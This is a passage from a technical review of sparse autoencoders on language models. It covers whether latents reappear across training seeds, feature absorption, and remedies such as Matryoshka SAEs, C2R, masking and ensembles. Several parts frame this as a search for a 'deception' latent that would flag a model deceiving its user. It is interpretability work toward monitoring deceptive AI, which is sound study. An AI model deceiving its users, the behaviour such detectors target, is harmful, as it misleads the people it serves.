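Here $c$ is the decoder similarity, $\rho$ is the activation similarity, and $r$ is the ratio of the overall size of the second latent's activations to that of the first. If two latents fire identically but their decoder similarity is 0.7, the error is 0.6, which is above Li's limit of 0.25. They would need a decoder similarity of at least 0.875 to pass. The two S latents in the example above have an error of 0.2, so they would pass even though one misses a fifth of the words. A searcher who wants to use a latent as a detector should therefore compare the cases on which the latents fire, along with their directions and effects.

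In the language model SAEs that Lim and colleagues trained, latents with similar directions seem to have fired on similar inputs. At k values of 64 and 128, the activations of stable latents and their best matches had a median correlation of 0.90. The correlation with the second-best match was almost zero.

### Should consistency be a standard measure?

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers should routinely report how well different training runs agree, alongside sparsity and reconstruction error. If each run produces different latents, researchers have to interpret them all again, and others can't easily replicate findings about them. A latent that appears in only one run may also be an accident of that run.

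Song and colleagues propose measuring consistency by matching decoder directions from two training runs one-to-one and averaging the absolute cosine similarity of the pairs. TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents scored about 0.80 on Pythia-160M, and they conclude that pessimism about consistency is excessive.

The score is an average similarity, so a score of 0.80 doesn't mean that 80% of the latents are shared. In the three-latent example, the average was 0.72 even though one of the three latents had no good match. Song and colleagues also chose the training settings that gave each SAE design its highest score, so their results show what is achievable rather than typical. Even so, about 83% of the matched pairs in the TopK SAEs had a similarity above 0.58. This suggests considerably more agreement than Paulo and Belrose found for the same model, although Song and colleagues used half as many latents,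 studied a different part of the network and didn't compare encoders.

Song and colleagues also found that TopK SAEs were more consistent than ReLU ones, while Paulo and Belrose found the reverse. Many latents in Song and colleagues' ReLU SAEs rarely fired, which lowered their average consistency. Paulo and Belrose compared the designs at equal sparsity, whereas Song and colleagues tuned each design for consistency. It isn't clear which of these differences matters most, so neither result shows that one design is more stable in general.

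Song and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect consistency from TopK. Suppose two dictionaries both rebuild the data perfectly with $k$ active latents, and neither can represent the same activation with two different sets of $k$ latents. Given enough varied data, the two dictionaries must be identical except for the order and scale of their latents. However, real SAEs don't rebuild activations perfectly, and the theorem assumes about $3.6 \times 10^{16}$ examples for 16,384 latents, even with only two active at a time. Less data may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

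In their experiments on artificial data, the results depended heavily on how the number of latents compared with the number of features. With 16 of each, TopK SAEs recovered the true directions with an average similarity of 0.97. In another experiment, with 160 latents for 80 features, each run still matched the true features well, at 0.95, but different runs agreed with one another at only 0.77 because they used their spare latents differently. Two runs can therefore disagree even when neither has missed a feature. With 80 latents for 800 features, the similarity to the true features fell to 0.75 and the agreement between runs to 0.60.

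In Pythia, agreement was strongest for latents that fired often:

| Activations per million tokens | Latents | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

Two runs can therefore have a good overall score but agree poorly on rare concepts, which narrow dictionaries also tend to leave out. Paulo and Belrose found a similar pattern at the extremes, although many of their orphans fired more often than latents that all the runs shared.

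Song and colleagues also checked whether latents with similar directions have similar meanings. They used a language model to explain the latents in each pair and rate the similarity of the two explanations from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3, while those with the lowest similarities averaged 1.7. Each average covers only 20 pairs, but the difference is large.

One objection to the proposal by Song and colleagues draws on Paulo and Belrose's view that a dictionary is only one useful way to divide up activations. Song and colleagues reply that such a division is more useful when its parts are stable. Another objection is that insisting on consistency could hold back exploratory work. Song and colleagues accept that a single run is enough for exploration, but not for claims about safety.

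A more serious limitation is that runs can share the same error. Absorption lowers the sparsity penalty whatever the seed, so training in every run favors leaving the S latent off for common words such as "short". A score based on decoder directions wouldn't reveal this even if only one run had the problem.

An average over the whole dictionary also doesn't show how reliably a particular latent appears. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) estimates each latent's probability of reappearing by counting how many other runs contain a match for it.

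## When a latent does not reappear, is the concept lost?

If a second run has no match for a latent, the latent may have been an accident of the first run. It may also represent something real that the second run captures with other latents, or fails to capture. Comparing two runs can't distinguish these cases, but comparing many runs can at least show which latents recur.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 SAEs that differed only in their seeds. Each was a TopK SAE with 16,384 latents and k = 64, trained on a billion activations from the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7. They picked one run as the anchor. For each of its latents, they counted how many of the other 95 runs had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The fraction of runs with a match is the latent's estimated reappearance probability:

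$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{r=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\Big[\max_j \cos\big(d_i,\, d_j^{(r)}\big) \ge 0.7\Big]$$

On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the runs. About 52% of the latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the runs (at least 91 of the 95). About 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5% of the runs (at most four). The remaining 38% must have reappeared in about 60% of the runs on average to produce the overall mean. Elsewhere in the paper, the figures for the same layer and width are 45% stable and 8% unstable, so the exact split is uncertain by several percentage points.

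### How stability varies

Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the measurement with other SAE designs on the same layer. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction accounts for:

| Design | L0 | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
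| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several values of k. The ReLU SAEs were by far the most stable, but they also reconstructed the activations worst. They may be stable partly because every run leaves out the same things, which wouldn't help someone looking for a concept. But accurate reconstruction doesn't require instability. The JumpReLU SAE with an L0 of 93 explained as much variance as the TopK SAE with an L0 of 80 and had a third as many unstable latents.

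Lengthening training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens reduced the unstable share at first, but the share then levelled off near 8%.

The share of unstable latents also varies widely by model and layer. With 16,384 latents, it was 22% at layer 4 of GPT-2 and 3% at layer 10. At layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B, it was 0.5%. The highest share was 47%, in an SAE with 65,536 latents at layer 7 of Pythia-160M.

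### Reconciling 75% with 42% and 30%

An average reappearance probability of 0.75 means that a run shares about 75% of its latents with another run, on average. Paulo and Belrose found that runs shared 42% of their latents for Pythia 160M and 30% for Llama 3 8B.

The studies' different matching rules explain some of the gap between their results. Gerasimov and colleagues counted a latent as matched if any latent in the other run had a similar decoder direction, while Paulo and Belrose also required the encoders to match. Allowing two latents to match the same latent in the other run made little difference in either study.

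They also tested Pythia-160M with 32,768 latents, the width that Paulo and Belrose used. Depending on the layer, 53% to 57% of the latents were stable, so at least about that share must have a match in any one other run. The model and width therefore can't explain why Paulo and Belrose found only 42%. The two studies used different matching rules, and Paulo and Belrose used the output of a feedforward layer instead of the residual stream. Other training settings may also have differed.

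Width probably matters for Llama, since those SAEs had about 131,000 latents. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compares seeds at three widths within one family of SAEs, using the same matching method. The share of matched latents was 91.8% at 512 latents, 87.0% at 4,096 and 54.5% at 32,768, although k also doubled at the largest width. The number of matched latents still rose from 470 to 17,856, so a wide dictionary can contain many more reproducible latents than a narrow one even when a smaller share of its latents is reproducible.

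### What unstable latents respond to

Gerasimov and colleagues measured how much the unstable latents matter by masking them (setting their activations to zero). Unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so the researchers masked four unstable latents for every stable one. Masking stable latents still damaged the reconstruction much more. It also damaged GPT-2's next-token predictions more when the researchers fed the masked reconstruction back into the model.

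Stable and unstable latents also respond to different things. A language model wrote an explanation of each latent, and Gerasimov and colleagues kept the explanations that predicted the latent's activity reasonably well. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the explanations for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%. For example, one unstable latent responded to words starting with "Tor", and one stable latent responded to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. Using only the explanation, GPT-5 correctly classified latents as stable or unstable in 88 of 100 cases.

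This is mildly encouraging for someone searching for a deception latent, because deception is much more like the subjects of stable latents than like a fragment of a word. But these are only tendencies among the latents that a run learned. An unstable latent can also have a clear meaning, as Paulo and Belrose's unmatched latent for country names in court citations does.

A good explanation is also weak evidence that a latent will reappear. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. Few of the latents were stable, but their explanations could still score highly. A latent can therefore seem meaningful from its top examples even when it is an accident of training.

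### Different axes in the same region

A latent might fail to reappear because the new run divides up the same part of activation space differently. Suppose three latents in run A have perpendicular directions $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$, and three latents in run B have these directions:

$$b_1 = \tfrac{1}{3}(2a_1 + 2a_2 - a_3)$$

$$b_2 = \tfrac{1}{3}(-a_1 + 2a_2 + 2a_3)$$

$$b_3 = \tfrac{1}{3}(2a_1 - a_2 + 2a_3)$$

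These are also perpendicular and have length 1. The highest cosine similarity between a latent in A and one in B is 2/3, just below the threshold, so no latent in A has a match in B. Yet the two sets span the same three-dimensional space.

*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) gives a short general proof for a linear autoencoder. If $W$ is a decoder with perpendicular directions of length 1 and $Q$ is a rotation, the rotated decoder $W' = WQ$ satisfies

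$$W'W'^\top = WQQ^\top W^\top = WW^\top,$$

so both give the same reconstruction of every input. Any linear probe that uses all the latents of one can be rewritten for the other with identical output. A probe limited to a few latents has no such guarantee. A concept that one latent represents in run A might need all three in run B.

In an SAE, sparsity normally prevents this kind of rotation. An activation that points along $a_1$ needs one latent in run A but three in run B, so training will favour run A's axes if such activations are common. The axes can vary between runs only where no choice is clearly sparser than the others.

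Gerasimov and colleagues looked for signs of this freedom in the 96 GPT-2 dictionaries by measuring effective rank, roughly the number of dimensions over which a set of directions spreads. Unstable latents spread over 59% to 65% of the available dimensions, compared with about 80% for equally large sets of stable latents. The unstable latents also occupied much the same region from run to run, since the main directions from one run accounted for the unstable latents in a second run almost as well as the second run's own main directions did. They conclude that instability often reflects different choices of axes within a shared region.

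The unstable latents spread over a region of roughly 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions in GPT-2's activations. Two runs could both have latents throughout a region that large, and one could still fail to represent a particular direction in it. The overlap shows that unstable latents aren't random noise, but it doesn't guarantee that a concept missing from one dictionary is in the other.

### A plane with twenty features

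Gerasimov and colleagues tested the idea with artificial data in 32 dimensions. Of their 100 features, 80 had directions with no special relation to one another, and the other 20 all lay in a single plane. They made each input by adding eight features at strength 1, then trained TopK SAEs with several seeds.

The latents for the 80 ordinary features reappeared almost every time and closely matched the true directions. The latents for the 20 features in the plane reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25 and matched the true directions much less closely.

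The true features are hard to identify because they all lie in a plane. However many of the 20 are present, their sum is a single point in that plane, and an SAE can reconstruct the point with a couple of latents that match none of the features exactly. Using the true directions would therefore do little to improve the reconstruction.

But a free choice of axes in the plane can't be the whole explanation. A cosine similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46°, so if each run spread just four latents evenly around the plane, every direction in it would be within 45° of one of them and would count as matched. A probability of 0.25 therefore suggests that many of the learned latents point partly out of the plane, or that the runs use very few latents for it. The regions that Gerasimov and colleagues recovered from different runs were more similar than chance would predict, but this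 could be true even if some latents pointed partly out of the plane.

They could still recover some of the missing features from the activations. They selected inputs on which exactly one unstable latent fired, and added that latent's contribution back to the reconstruction error:

$$x - \hat{x} + f_j(x)\,d_j$$

If the SAE has reconstructed the ordinary features correctly, the remainder is the one true feature from the plane. Sorting these remainders into 20 clusters and using the cluster centres as new decoder directions matched the true features much better. This worked because the number of features to look for was known, which is not the case for a language model.

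The experiment shows that shared planes can cause instability, and the measurements on GPT-2 are consistent with a similar cause there. The paper doesn't claim that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way.

### Concepts that lie on a curve

Some concepts have no natural set of axes. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studied concepts whose values change gradually, such as dates, temperatures and colours. In Llama 3.1 8B, the activations for such a concept lie along a curved shape, or manifold. The days of the week form a ring, as they do in Mistral 7B, and colours lie on a bowl-shaped surface. Moving an activation from the typical position for Wednesday towards the one for Thursday changed the model's output smoothly, so the model uses these shapes.

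An SAE can represent a curve in two ways. In what Bhalla and colleagues call capture, a small, fixed group of latents spans the space that contains the curve, and how strongly each one fires changes along it. In what they call tiling, each latent fires on one stretch of the curve. The SAEs they trained on Llama fell between the two, using many partly redundant latents for each curve. For calendar years, some latents responded to the final digit, so they fired once a decade, while others responded to the decade itself.

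A curve can have many equally good tilings. If one run has a latent for the 1990s, another might have latents for 1985 to 1994 and 1995 to 2004. Someone who wants a detector for the 1990s will find it only in the first run. Bhalla and colleagues argue that we should therefore expect different seeds to give different latents. This is an explanation of other people's findings, since their own main experiments compare SAE designs rather than seeds. The explanation fits the effect of k. In their experiments on artificial curves, a high k led to many redundant latents, and in GPT-2 a higher k made more latents unstable.

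Tiling can also make two runs look more alike than they are. Suppose each run covers a ring with four evenly spaced latents, and the second run's latents are rotated by 45°. Every latent then has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with its nearest neighbour in the other run, which passes the threshold. But if each latent fires on a quarter of the ring, it shares only half of its inputs with its match.

The same problem may affect concepts that matter more for safety, if they come in degrees. Bhalla and colleagues found one curve in Llama that orders scientific texts by how uncertain their measurements are. If a model represents honesty on a similar scale, the boundary of a "deception" latent could differ between runs.

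### Why crowded latents come back

In Pythia-70M, Lim and colleagues found that latents with many close neighbours reappear more often than those with few. This is the opposite of what we would expect if unstable latents came from crowded regions where training can easily rotate the axes. Ranking latents by crowding alone placed a stable latent above an unstable one 82% of the time, compared with 61% for firing frequency alone.

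A latent in a crowded region may have a match in another run for two reasons. The region may contain important concepts that every run represents with many latents. Or it may contain so many directions that one matches the latent by chance, even if it represents something else.

Two checks favour the first explanation. Lim and colleagues randomly rotated the other run's whole dictionary, which kept its crowded regions but moved them elsewhere, and no latent then had a match above 0.7. The activations of matched latents were also more strongly correlated in crowded regions, at 0.95 for the most crowded tenth of latents and 0.87 for the most isolated tenth. Chance matches would have produced a lower correlation in crowded regions.

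So when a latent does reappear, its match usually responds to the same things. The match may still affect the model differently, as Li found in image models.

These results don't contradict the idea of shared regions, because Lim and colleagues' activation test covers latents that have a match, while the idea is meant to explain latents that don't. The unstable latents in GPT-2 also needn't be crowded. About 1,600 of them occupy 450 to 500 dimensions, compared with about 8,600 stable latents in somewhat over 600, so the unstable latents' region is much less densely filled.

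### Is absorption the cause?

Paulo and Belrose argue that absorption isn't the main cause of the differences between runs, even though it also changes which latents fire on a concept. Their reason is that a lower L0 and longer training both make absorption worse but runs more alike. Only greater width increases both absorption and the differences between runs. The GPT-2 results support their argument, since the share of unstable latents more than doubled as k rose from 32 to 80.

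This is good evidence that absorption doesn't produce most of the unmatched latents. It is weaker evidence that absorption is the same in every run, because absorption is hard to detect from decoder directions. The parent's direction stays the same, and if both features are equally strong, the child's changes from $c$ to $(c+p)/\sqrt{2}$, which has a cosine similarity of 0.707 with $c$. Even if absorption were complete in one run and absent in the other, both latents would therefore have similarities across runs above the threshold of 0.7.

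Paulo and Belrose also compared encoders, which makes their test more sensitive. In the simple model of absorption, the parent's encoder changes from $p$ to $p - c$, and the similarity between the two is again 0.707. If the parent loses cases to two children, the similarity falls to 0.58 and the match fails. Paulo and Belrose looked for absorption directly and found none in their SAEs, but caution that the existing test may not work on the output of feedforward layers.

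Absorption and seed dependence could also interact. A latent for words starting with "Tor" could absorb the first letter T, and Gerasimov and colleagues found that latents of this kind are often unstable. In a run without that latent, the general T latent might fire on "Toronto". The general latent would then reappear in every run but miss different words. This is a conjecture, but comparing the words that the T latents miss in several runs would test it.

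### Counting latents instead of concepts

A reappearance probability of 0.75 is an average over the latents that the anchor run learned. A run is more likely to learn the concepts that most runs learn, so the average is weighted toward those concepts and is not the chance that a run contains any given concept.

The following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose a model has 1,000 concepts. Half of them get a latent in 90% of runs and the other half in 10% of runs, independently from one run to the next:

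| | Concepts | In the first run | Also in the second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to learn | 500 | 450 | 405 |
| Hard to learn | 500 | 50 | 5 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 | 410 |

Of the first run's 500 latents, 410 reappear in the second, or 82%. But each run contains only half of the concepts. In general, if $p$ is the chance that a run learns a concept, the average concept appears in a share $\mathbb{E}[p]$ of runs, while the average latent reappears in a share

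$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[p^2]}{\mathbb{E}[p]} = \mathbb{E}[p] + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{\mathbb{E}[p]}.$$

The second number is larger unless all concepts are equally easy to learn.

A concept missing from the first run has only about an 18% chance of appearing in the second. Of the 500 missing concepts, 50 are easy to learn and 450 are hard, and the second run will contain about 45 of each, or 90 in total. If the model has another 1,000 concepts that no run ever learns, latents will still reappear 82% of the time, but each run will contain only a quarter of the model's concepts.

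The size of the bias in GPT-2 depends on whether the unstable latents represent separate concepts. A latent with a reappearance probability of 0.05 appears in only one run in 20, so for each one in the anchor run there should be about 20 like it across all possible runs. If each of these represented a separate concept, a rough calculation from the reported figures suggests that the average concept would appear in at most a third of runs, not three quarters. If most of them are different axes for the same few regions, this correction is much too large.

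With artificial data, researchers can avoid the problem by starting from the true features instead of the latents. Tajfar and Tajfar (2026), in *When can an interpretability claim be trusted?*, trained small dictionaries with three seeds on features they had chosen themselves. For 55% of the features, at least one run recovered the feature and at least one didn't. Even so, the dictionaries were almost equally good overall, as the average similarity between a feature and its best latent changed by no more than 0.0054 across runs. Their threshold for counting a feature as recovered is generally much stricter than 0.7, which makes such differences between runs more likely. AI systems drafted the experiment code and the text, so the result needs independent replication.

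### Low impact and rare targets

Gerasimov and colleagues' masking tests make it reasonable to ignore unstable latents when searching for a common, general concept. The tests would have detected a latent that helps GPT-2 predict a lot of ordinary text, and the latents they did detect were mostly stable.

These tests can miss the importance of a latent for a rare concept, because they average over all tokens. Suppose a latent fires on one token in a million, and removing it increases the model's loss on that token by 5, a huge effect. The average loss would rise by only 0.000005, and no test of this kind could distinguish that latent from a useless one. A latent that represents a model deceiving its user might be an example, since it would rarely fire on ordinary web text but would matter a great deal when it did.

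Masking also can't measure the importance of a concept that the run failed to learn, since there is no latent to mask. The reconstruction error doesn't help either, since a missing rare concept hardly raises it.

There is direct evidence that runs differ in the latents that fire rarely or weakly. Suvorikova and colleagues compared seeds using an optimal-transport measure that gives these latents little weight. Even so, in SAEs for four language models, these latents together contributed substantially to the disagreement between seeds in larger dictionaries.

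## Can changes to training close the gaps?

Absorption and seed dependence have different causes, so they need different remedies. Absorption lowers the usual training loss, but the loss can be changed so that it no longer does. Different seeds produce different dictionaries when several dictionaries have almost the same loss. Researchers have tried to reduce this variation by adding constraints that leave fewer good solutions and by combining several runs.

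### Dictionaries inside dictionaries

The best-tested remedy for absorption is the Matryoshka SAE, whose name refers to Russian nesting dolls. It comes from Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. One SAE contains several dictionaries of increasing size, each of which includes all the smaller ones. If $M$ is the set of sizes, the loss is

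$$L(x) = \sum_{m \in M} \Big\lVert x - b_{dec} - \sum_{i \le m} f_i(x)\,d_i \Big\rVert^2,$$

plus a small term that discourages dead latents. Each dictionary has to rebuild the activation without help from the latents outside it.

For example, the latent for the parent feature "starts with S" might be in the smallest dictionary, and the latent for its child "short" only in the largest. If the parent latent doesn't activate on "short", the smallest dictionary supplies neither direction, and its squared error is 2 instead of 1. If the child is present on 5% of inputs, absorption adds 0.05 to the smallest dictionary's average error, whereas it adds nothing in an ordinary SAE. Nesting doesn't remove the incentive for absorption, which still saves an active latent, but it means that absorption also increases the reconstruction error.

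Bussmann and colleagues first looked at a small model trained on children's stories. An ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, which fired on "she", "girl" and names such as Lily. In a 1,000-latent SAE, the female-words latent no longer fired on "Lily", because that name had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had a latent for Lily and a general female-words latent that still fired on the name.

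They then trained Matryoshka SAEs with 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The smallest nested dictionary had 2,048 latents. At an L0 of 40, the absorption score was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE. The Matryoshka SAE needed an average of one latent per first letter instead of three. However, it explained 70% of the variance, compared with 72% for the BatchTopK SAE, and took about 50% longer to train.

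The protection depends on which dictionaries contain the parent and child latents. If both are outside the second-largest dictionary, no dictionary contains one without the other, and training penalizes absorption as little as before. In the Gemma SAEs, this outermost group has 34,816 latents, more than half of the total. First letters are very general features, so they probably get latents in the inner dictionaries. A rarer concept such as deception could end up in the outermost group with its special cases, so the score for first letters may exaggerate the benefit for such a concept.

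### How nesting brings back mixing

The inner dictionaries of a Matryoshka SAE are narrow, and narrow SAEs tend to hedge, which means their latents include parts of correlated features. The larger dictionaries reuse the inner ones' decoder directions, so an inner latent that hedges keeps its mixed direction in the largest dictionary.

A short calculation shows the size of the effect. Suppose the parent latent fires at strength 1 whenever the parent is present and has the direction $p + hc$, where $c$ is the child's direction. The child is present in a fifth of the parent's cases. The average squared error on those cases is then

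$$\text{inner: } 0.2(1-h)^2 + 0.8h^2, \qquad \text{outer: } 0.8h^2.$$

In the outer dictionary, the child latent can supply the missing $1-h$ when the child is present, but removing the unwanted $hc$ when the child is absent would take another latent. An ordinary SAE with room for both latents has only the outer error, so the best $h$ is 0. For an inner dictionary alone, the best $h$ is 0.2. With one dictionary of each kind, the sum of their errors is lowest at $h = 1/9$, or about 0.11. With four inner dictionaries that lack the child, the best $h$ is about 0.17.

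One child at 0.17 hardly changes the parent's direction, but a general feature may have many children, and its latent would take on a little of each. In the toy experiment by Bussmann and colleagues, the Matryoshka latents matched the true features except for small overlaps with other features. These overlaps are consistent with this calculation but may have another cause. A nested SAE therefore gives a searcher a general latent with fewer gaps but a slightly less accurate direction.

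### Penalising latents that share a direction

Absorption leaves a trace in the decoder, because the child's direction comes to include the parent's. C2R, the training objective of Jin and colleagues, uses this. For each latent $i$, it finds the latent $j$ with the most similar decoder direction and adds the penalty

$$\rho_{ij}^2\,\big(\lVert z_i\rVert + \lVert z_j\rVert\big),$$

where $\rho_{ij}$ is their cosine similarity (or zero if that is negative) and $z_i$ lists the activations of latent $i$ on every input in the batch.

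In a batch of 100 inputs, let 20 contain only the parent and five contain both features, each at strength 1:

- With separate latents, the parent latent fires on 25 inputs and the child latent on five. The lengths of their activation lists are $\sqrt{25}$ and $\sqrt{5}$, which add up to 7.24.
- With absorption, the parent latent fires on 20 inputs at strength 1 and the child latent on five at strength $\sqrt{2}$. The lengths are $\sqrt{20}$ and $\sqrt{10}$, which add up to 7.63.

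The L1 penalty favours absorption here, but the sum of lengths favours separate latents. The similarity factor adds to their advantage, because separate latents have perpendicular directions and incur no penalty, while the absorbed pair has a $\rho^2$ of 0.5.

The sum of lengths on its own doesn't rule out all absorption. It rises only after the child latent has taken over more than a certain share of the parent (a third in this example). Jin and colleagues checked 4,555 absorbed pairs in real SAEs and found that 88.1% were past this point. Most of the others showed only slight absorption.

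Jin and colleagues also trained several designs under the same conditions, each with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 100. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, averaged over five seeds, the absorption score was 0.191 for BatchTopK, 0.066 for C2R and 0.036 for Matryoshka. OrtSAE, an earlier design that penalises similar decoder directions without considering activations, scored 0.082, which is within the margin of error of C2R's score. On Llama 3 8B, BatchTopK scored 0.147, C2R 0.041 and Matryoshka 0.035. They write that C2R has the lowest absorption on both models, but Matryoshka's scores are lower in their own results. C2R did score lowest on Qwen3 8B, where absorption was low for every design (below 0.01).

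The case for C2R is that it reduces absorption without making reconstruction worse. This advantage over Matryoshka is small, and it disappears at layer 20 of Gemma, where the two preserved the model's predictions equally well and Matryoshka still had slightly less absorption.

When two distinct features have similar directions, C2R's penalty pushes the SAE to merge their latents or move their directions further apart. If a model represents lying and joking in similar ways, C2R could distort both latents. The penalty is also weaker for pairs of latents that seldom fire. Jin and colleagues found that rare letters such as Q and X were absorbed no more than common ones, but they describe the SAE in that test as a BatchTopK SAE and don't say that they trained it with the penalty. The test also didn't cover features much rarer than Q, such as an AI system deceiving its user.

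### Hiding part of the text

A third approach changes the data. In *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) replace 30% of the tokens with an ellipsis before passing the text to the language model, then train the SAE on the resulting activations. They aim to separate features that usually occur together, so that the SAE is less likely to merge them.

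Adding masking to Matryoshka SAEs with 4,096 latents reduced full absorption at an L0 of 20 from 13.9% to 11.5% on Pythia-160M and from 9.2% to 5.4% on Gemma 2 2B, while the variance explained fell by less than one percentage point. At higher L0 values there was little absorption to remove, and on Gemma masking raised it from 1.0% to 2.7% at an L0 of 80.

It isn't obvious why masking should help with first letters. Replacing the words around "short" doesn't separate the word from its first letter, and replacing "short" itself removes both. Masking may work better for concepts that depend on context, but the absorption test doesn't cover those.

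### Making separate runs agree

The simplest remedy for seed dependence is a penalty on large weights. Jedryszek and Crook added $\lambda_w(\lVert W_{enc}\rVert^2 + \lVert W_{dec}\rVert^2)$ to the loss of TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M. Because they fixed the length of the decoder directions, only the encoder term had an effect. The share of live latents common to three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%.

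But at k = 40, the penalty also eliminated about nine tenths of the dictionary, leaving only 1,699 of the 16,384 latents. The number of shared latents therefore rose from about 330 (2% of 16,384) to about 600 (35% of 1,699), a much smaller increase than the percentages suggest. A language model also failed to give a valid explanation for 115 of 300 sampled surviving latents, whereas it gave one for all 300 sampled from the SAE without the penalty.

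Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty works mostly by making the dictionary smaller, and that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents might learn much the same things, but they haven't compared the two. They warn against using these SAEs where comprehensive coverage matters, as it does in a search for one concept.

Giving the latents a fixed order also limits the choice of solutions. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) extends the Matryoshka idea by treating the first latent as one dictionary, the first two as another, and so on. Swapping two latents then changes the loss, so the same latent should end up in the same position in different runs.

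They also prove that, if the data have only one possible sparse decomposition, the best dictionary contains the true features in order of frequency. The proof relies on the claim that minimising the loss over all the nested dictionaries also minimises the loss of the full one. The calculation above casts doubt on that claim for features that occur together, because the inner dictionary pulls the parent's direction away from the true one.

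On Gemma 2 2B, with 4,096 latents, the ordered SAEs put similar latents in similar positions. But on average, their decoder directions agreed less across seeds than those of Matryoshka SAEs. They agreed more only among the earliest latents, up to somewhere between the first 1,024 and the first 2,048. Reconstruction was slightly worse. If the most common features take the early positions, as they should in theory, then ordering improves agreement on common features, which matters least when searching for a rare concept.

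In 2025, Fel and colleagues introduced archetypal SAEs, which tie the decoder directions in every run to the same typical examples from the training data. They tested the method on image models. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov and colleagues tried it on text but could not get competitive reconstructions. They also tried giving more weight to errors in directions where activations vary little. This made runs agree more but substantially reduced the variance explained.

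### Combining several runs

Another approach is to keep the features from every run instead of making the runs agree. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025) do this in two ways in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*. The first, naive bagging, trains several SAEs with different seeds and averages their reconstructions. They prove that this is the same as joining the dictionaries into one and dividing each activation by the number of SAEs. The second, boosting, trains each new SAE on the error left by the previous ones.

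Gadgil and colleagues tested ensembles on three language models, the largest being Gemma 2 2B. They report that ensembles had better reconstruction and more agreement between runs than a single SAE with as many latents. Some of that agreement would arise even if the individual SAEs were no more reliable. For example, if a latent has a 10% chance of appearing in any one run, its chance of appearing somewhere in an ensemble of eight runs is $1 - 0.9^8$, or 57%.

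Joining dictionaries helps with concepts that only some runs learn, but not with absorption, because the training objective favors absorption in every run. Boosting doesn't help with absorption either. When the latent for "short" has absorbed the S direction, the reconstruction is still exact, so the error passed to the next SAE contains no sign that the S latent failed to fire. Boosting is better suited to concepts that the first SAE left out of its reconstruction.

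Gerasimov and colleagues combined GPT-2 SAEs more selectively. They pooled latents from many runs, adding a latent only if its cosine similarity with every latent already in the pool was below 0.7. They then used the 16,384 pooled latents that reappeared most often to initialize a new SAE, which they trained briefly on about 2 million tokens.

The new SAE had far fewer unstable latents and explained about as much variance as an ordinary SAE given the same extra training. Its best single latents classified texts slightly better (0.673 compared with 0.656), but it did slightly worse on two tests of removing specific concepts. An SAE built from the latents that reappeared least often reconstructed its inputs less accurately than one trained for the same short time from random weights.

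### The results side by side

Only the first three rows of the table come from matching experiments, on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with an L0 of 100. Their reconstruction score measures how well the SAE's output preserves the model's predictions when it replaces the activations, and a perfect score is 1.

| Method | Gap addressed | Language models tested | Absorption or overlap between runs | Reconstruction |
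|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | Absorption, splitting | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B | Absorption 0.191 → 0.036 | 0.962 → 0.960 |
| C2R | Absorption, splitting | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B | Absorption 0.191 → 0.066 | 0.962 → 0.963 |
| OrtSAE | Absorption, splitting | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B | Absorption 0.191 → 0.082 | 0.962 → 0.962 |
| Masking, added to Matryoshka | Absorption | Pythia-160M, Gemma 2 2B | Gemma, L0 of 20: full absorption 9.2% → 5.4% | Variance explained 53.5% → 53.1% |
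| Weight penalty | Seed dependence | Pythia-70M | Shared live latents under 2% → about 35% | Benchmark trade-offs often among the best |
| Ordered latents | Seed dependence | Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B | Gemma: below Matryoshka overall, above it for the earliest latents | Slightly worse |
| Archetypal | Seed dependence | Mainly image models | No figure for text | Not competitive on text |
| Ensembles | Seed dependence | GELU-1L, Pythia-160M, Gemma 2 2B | More overlap than one SAE of equal size | Better |
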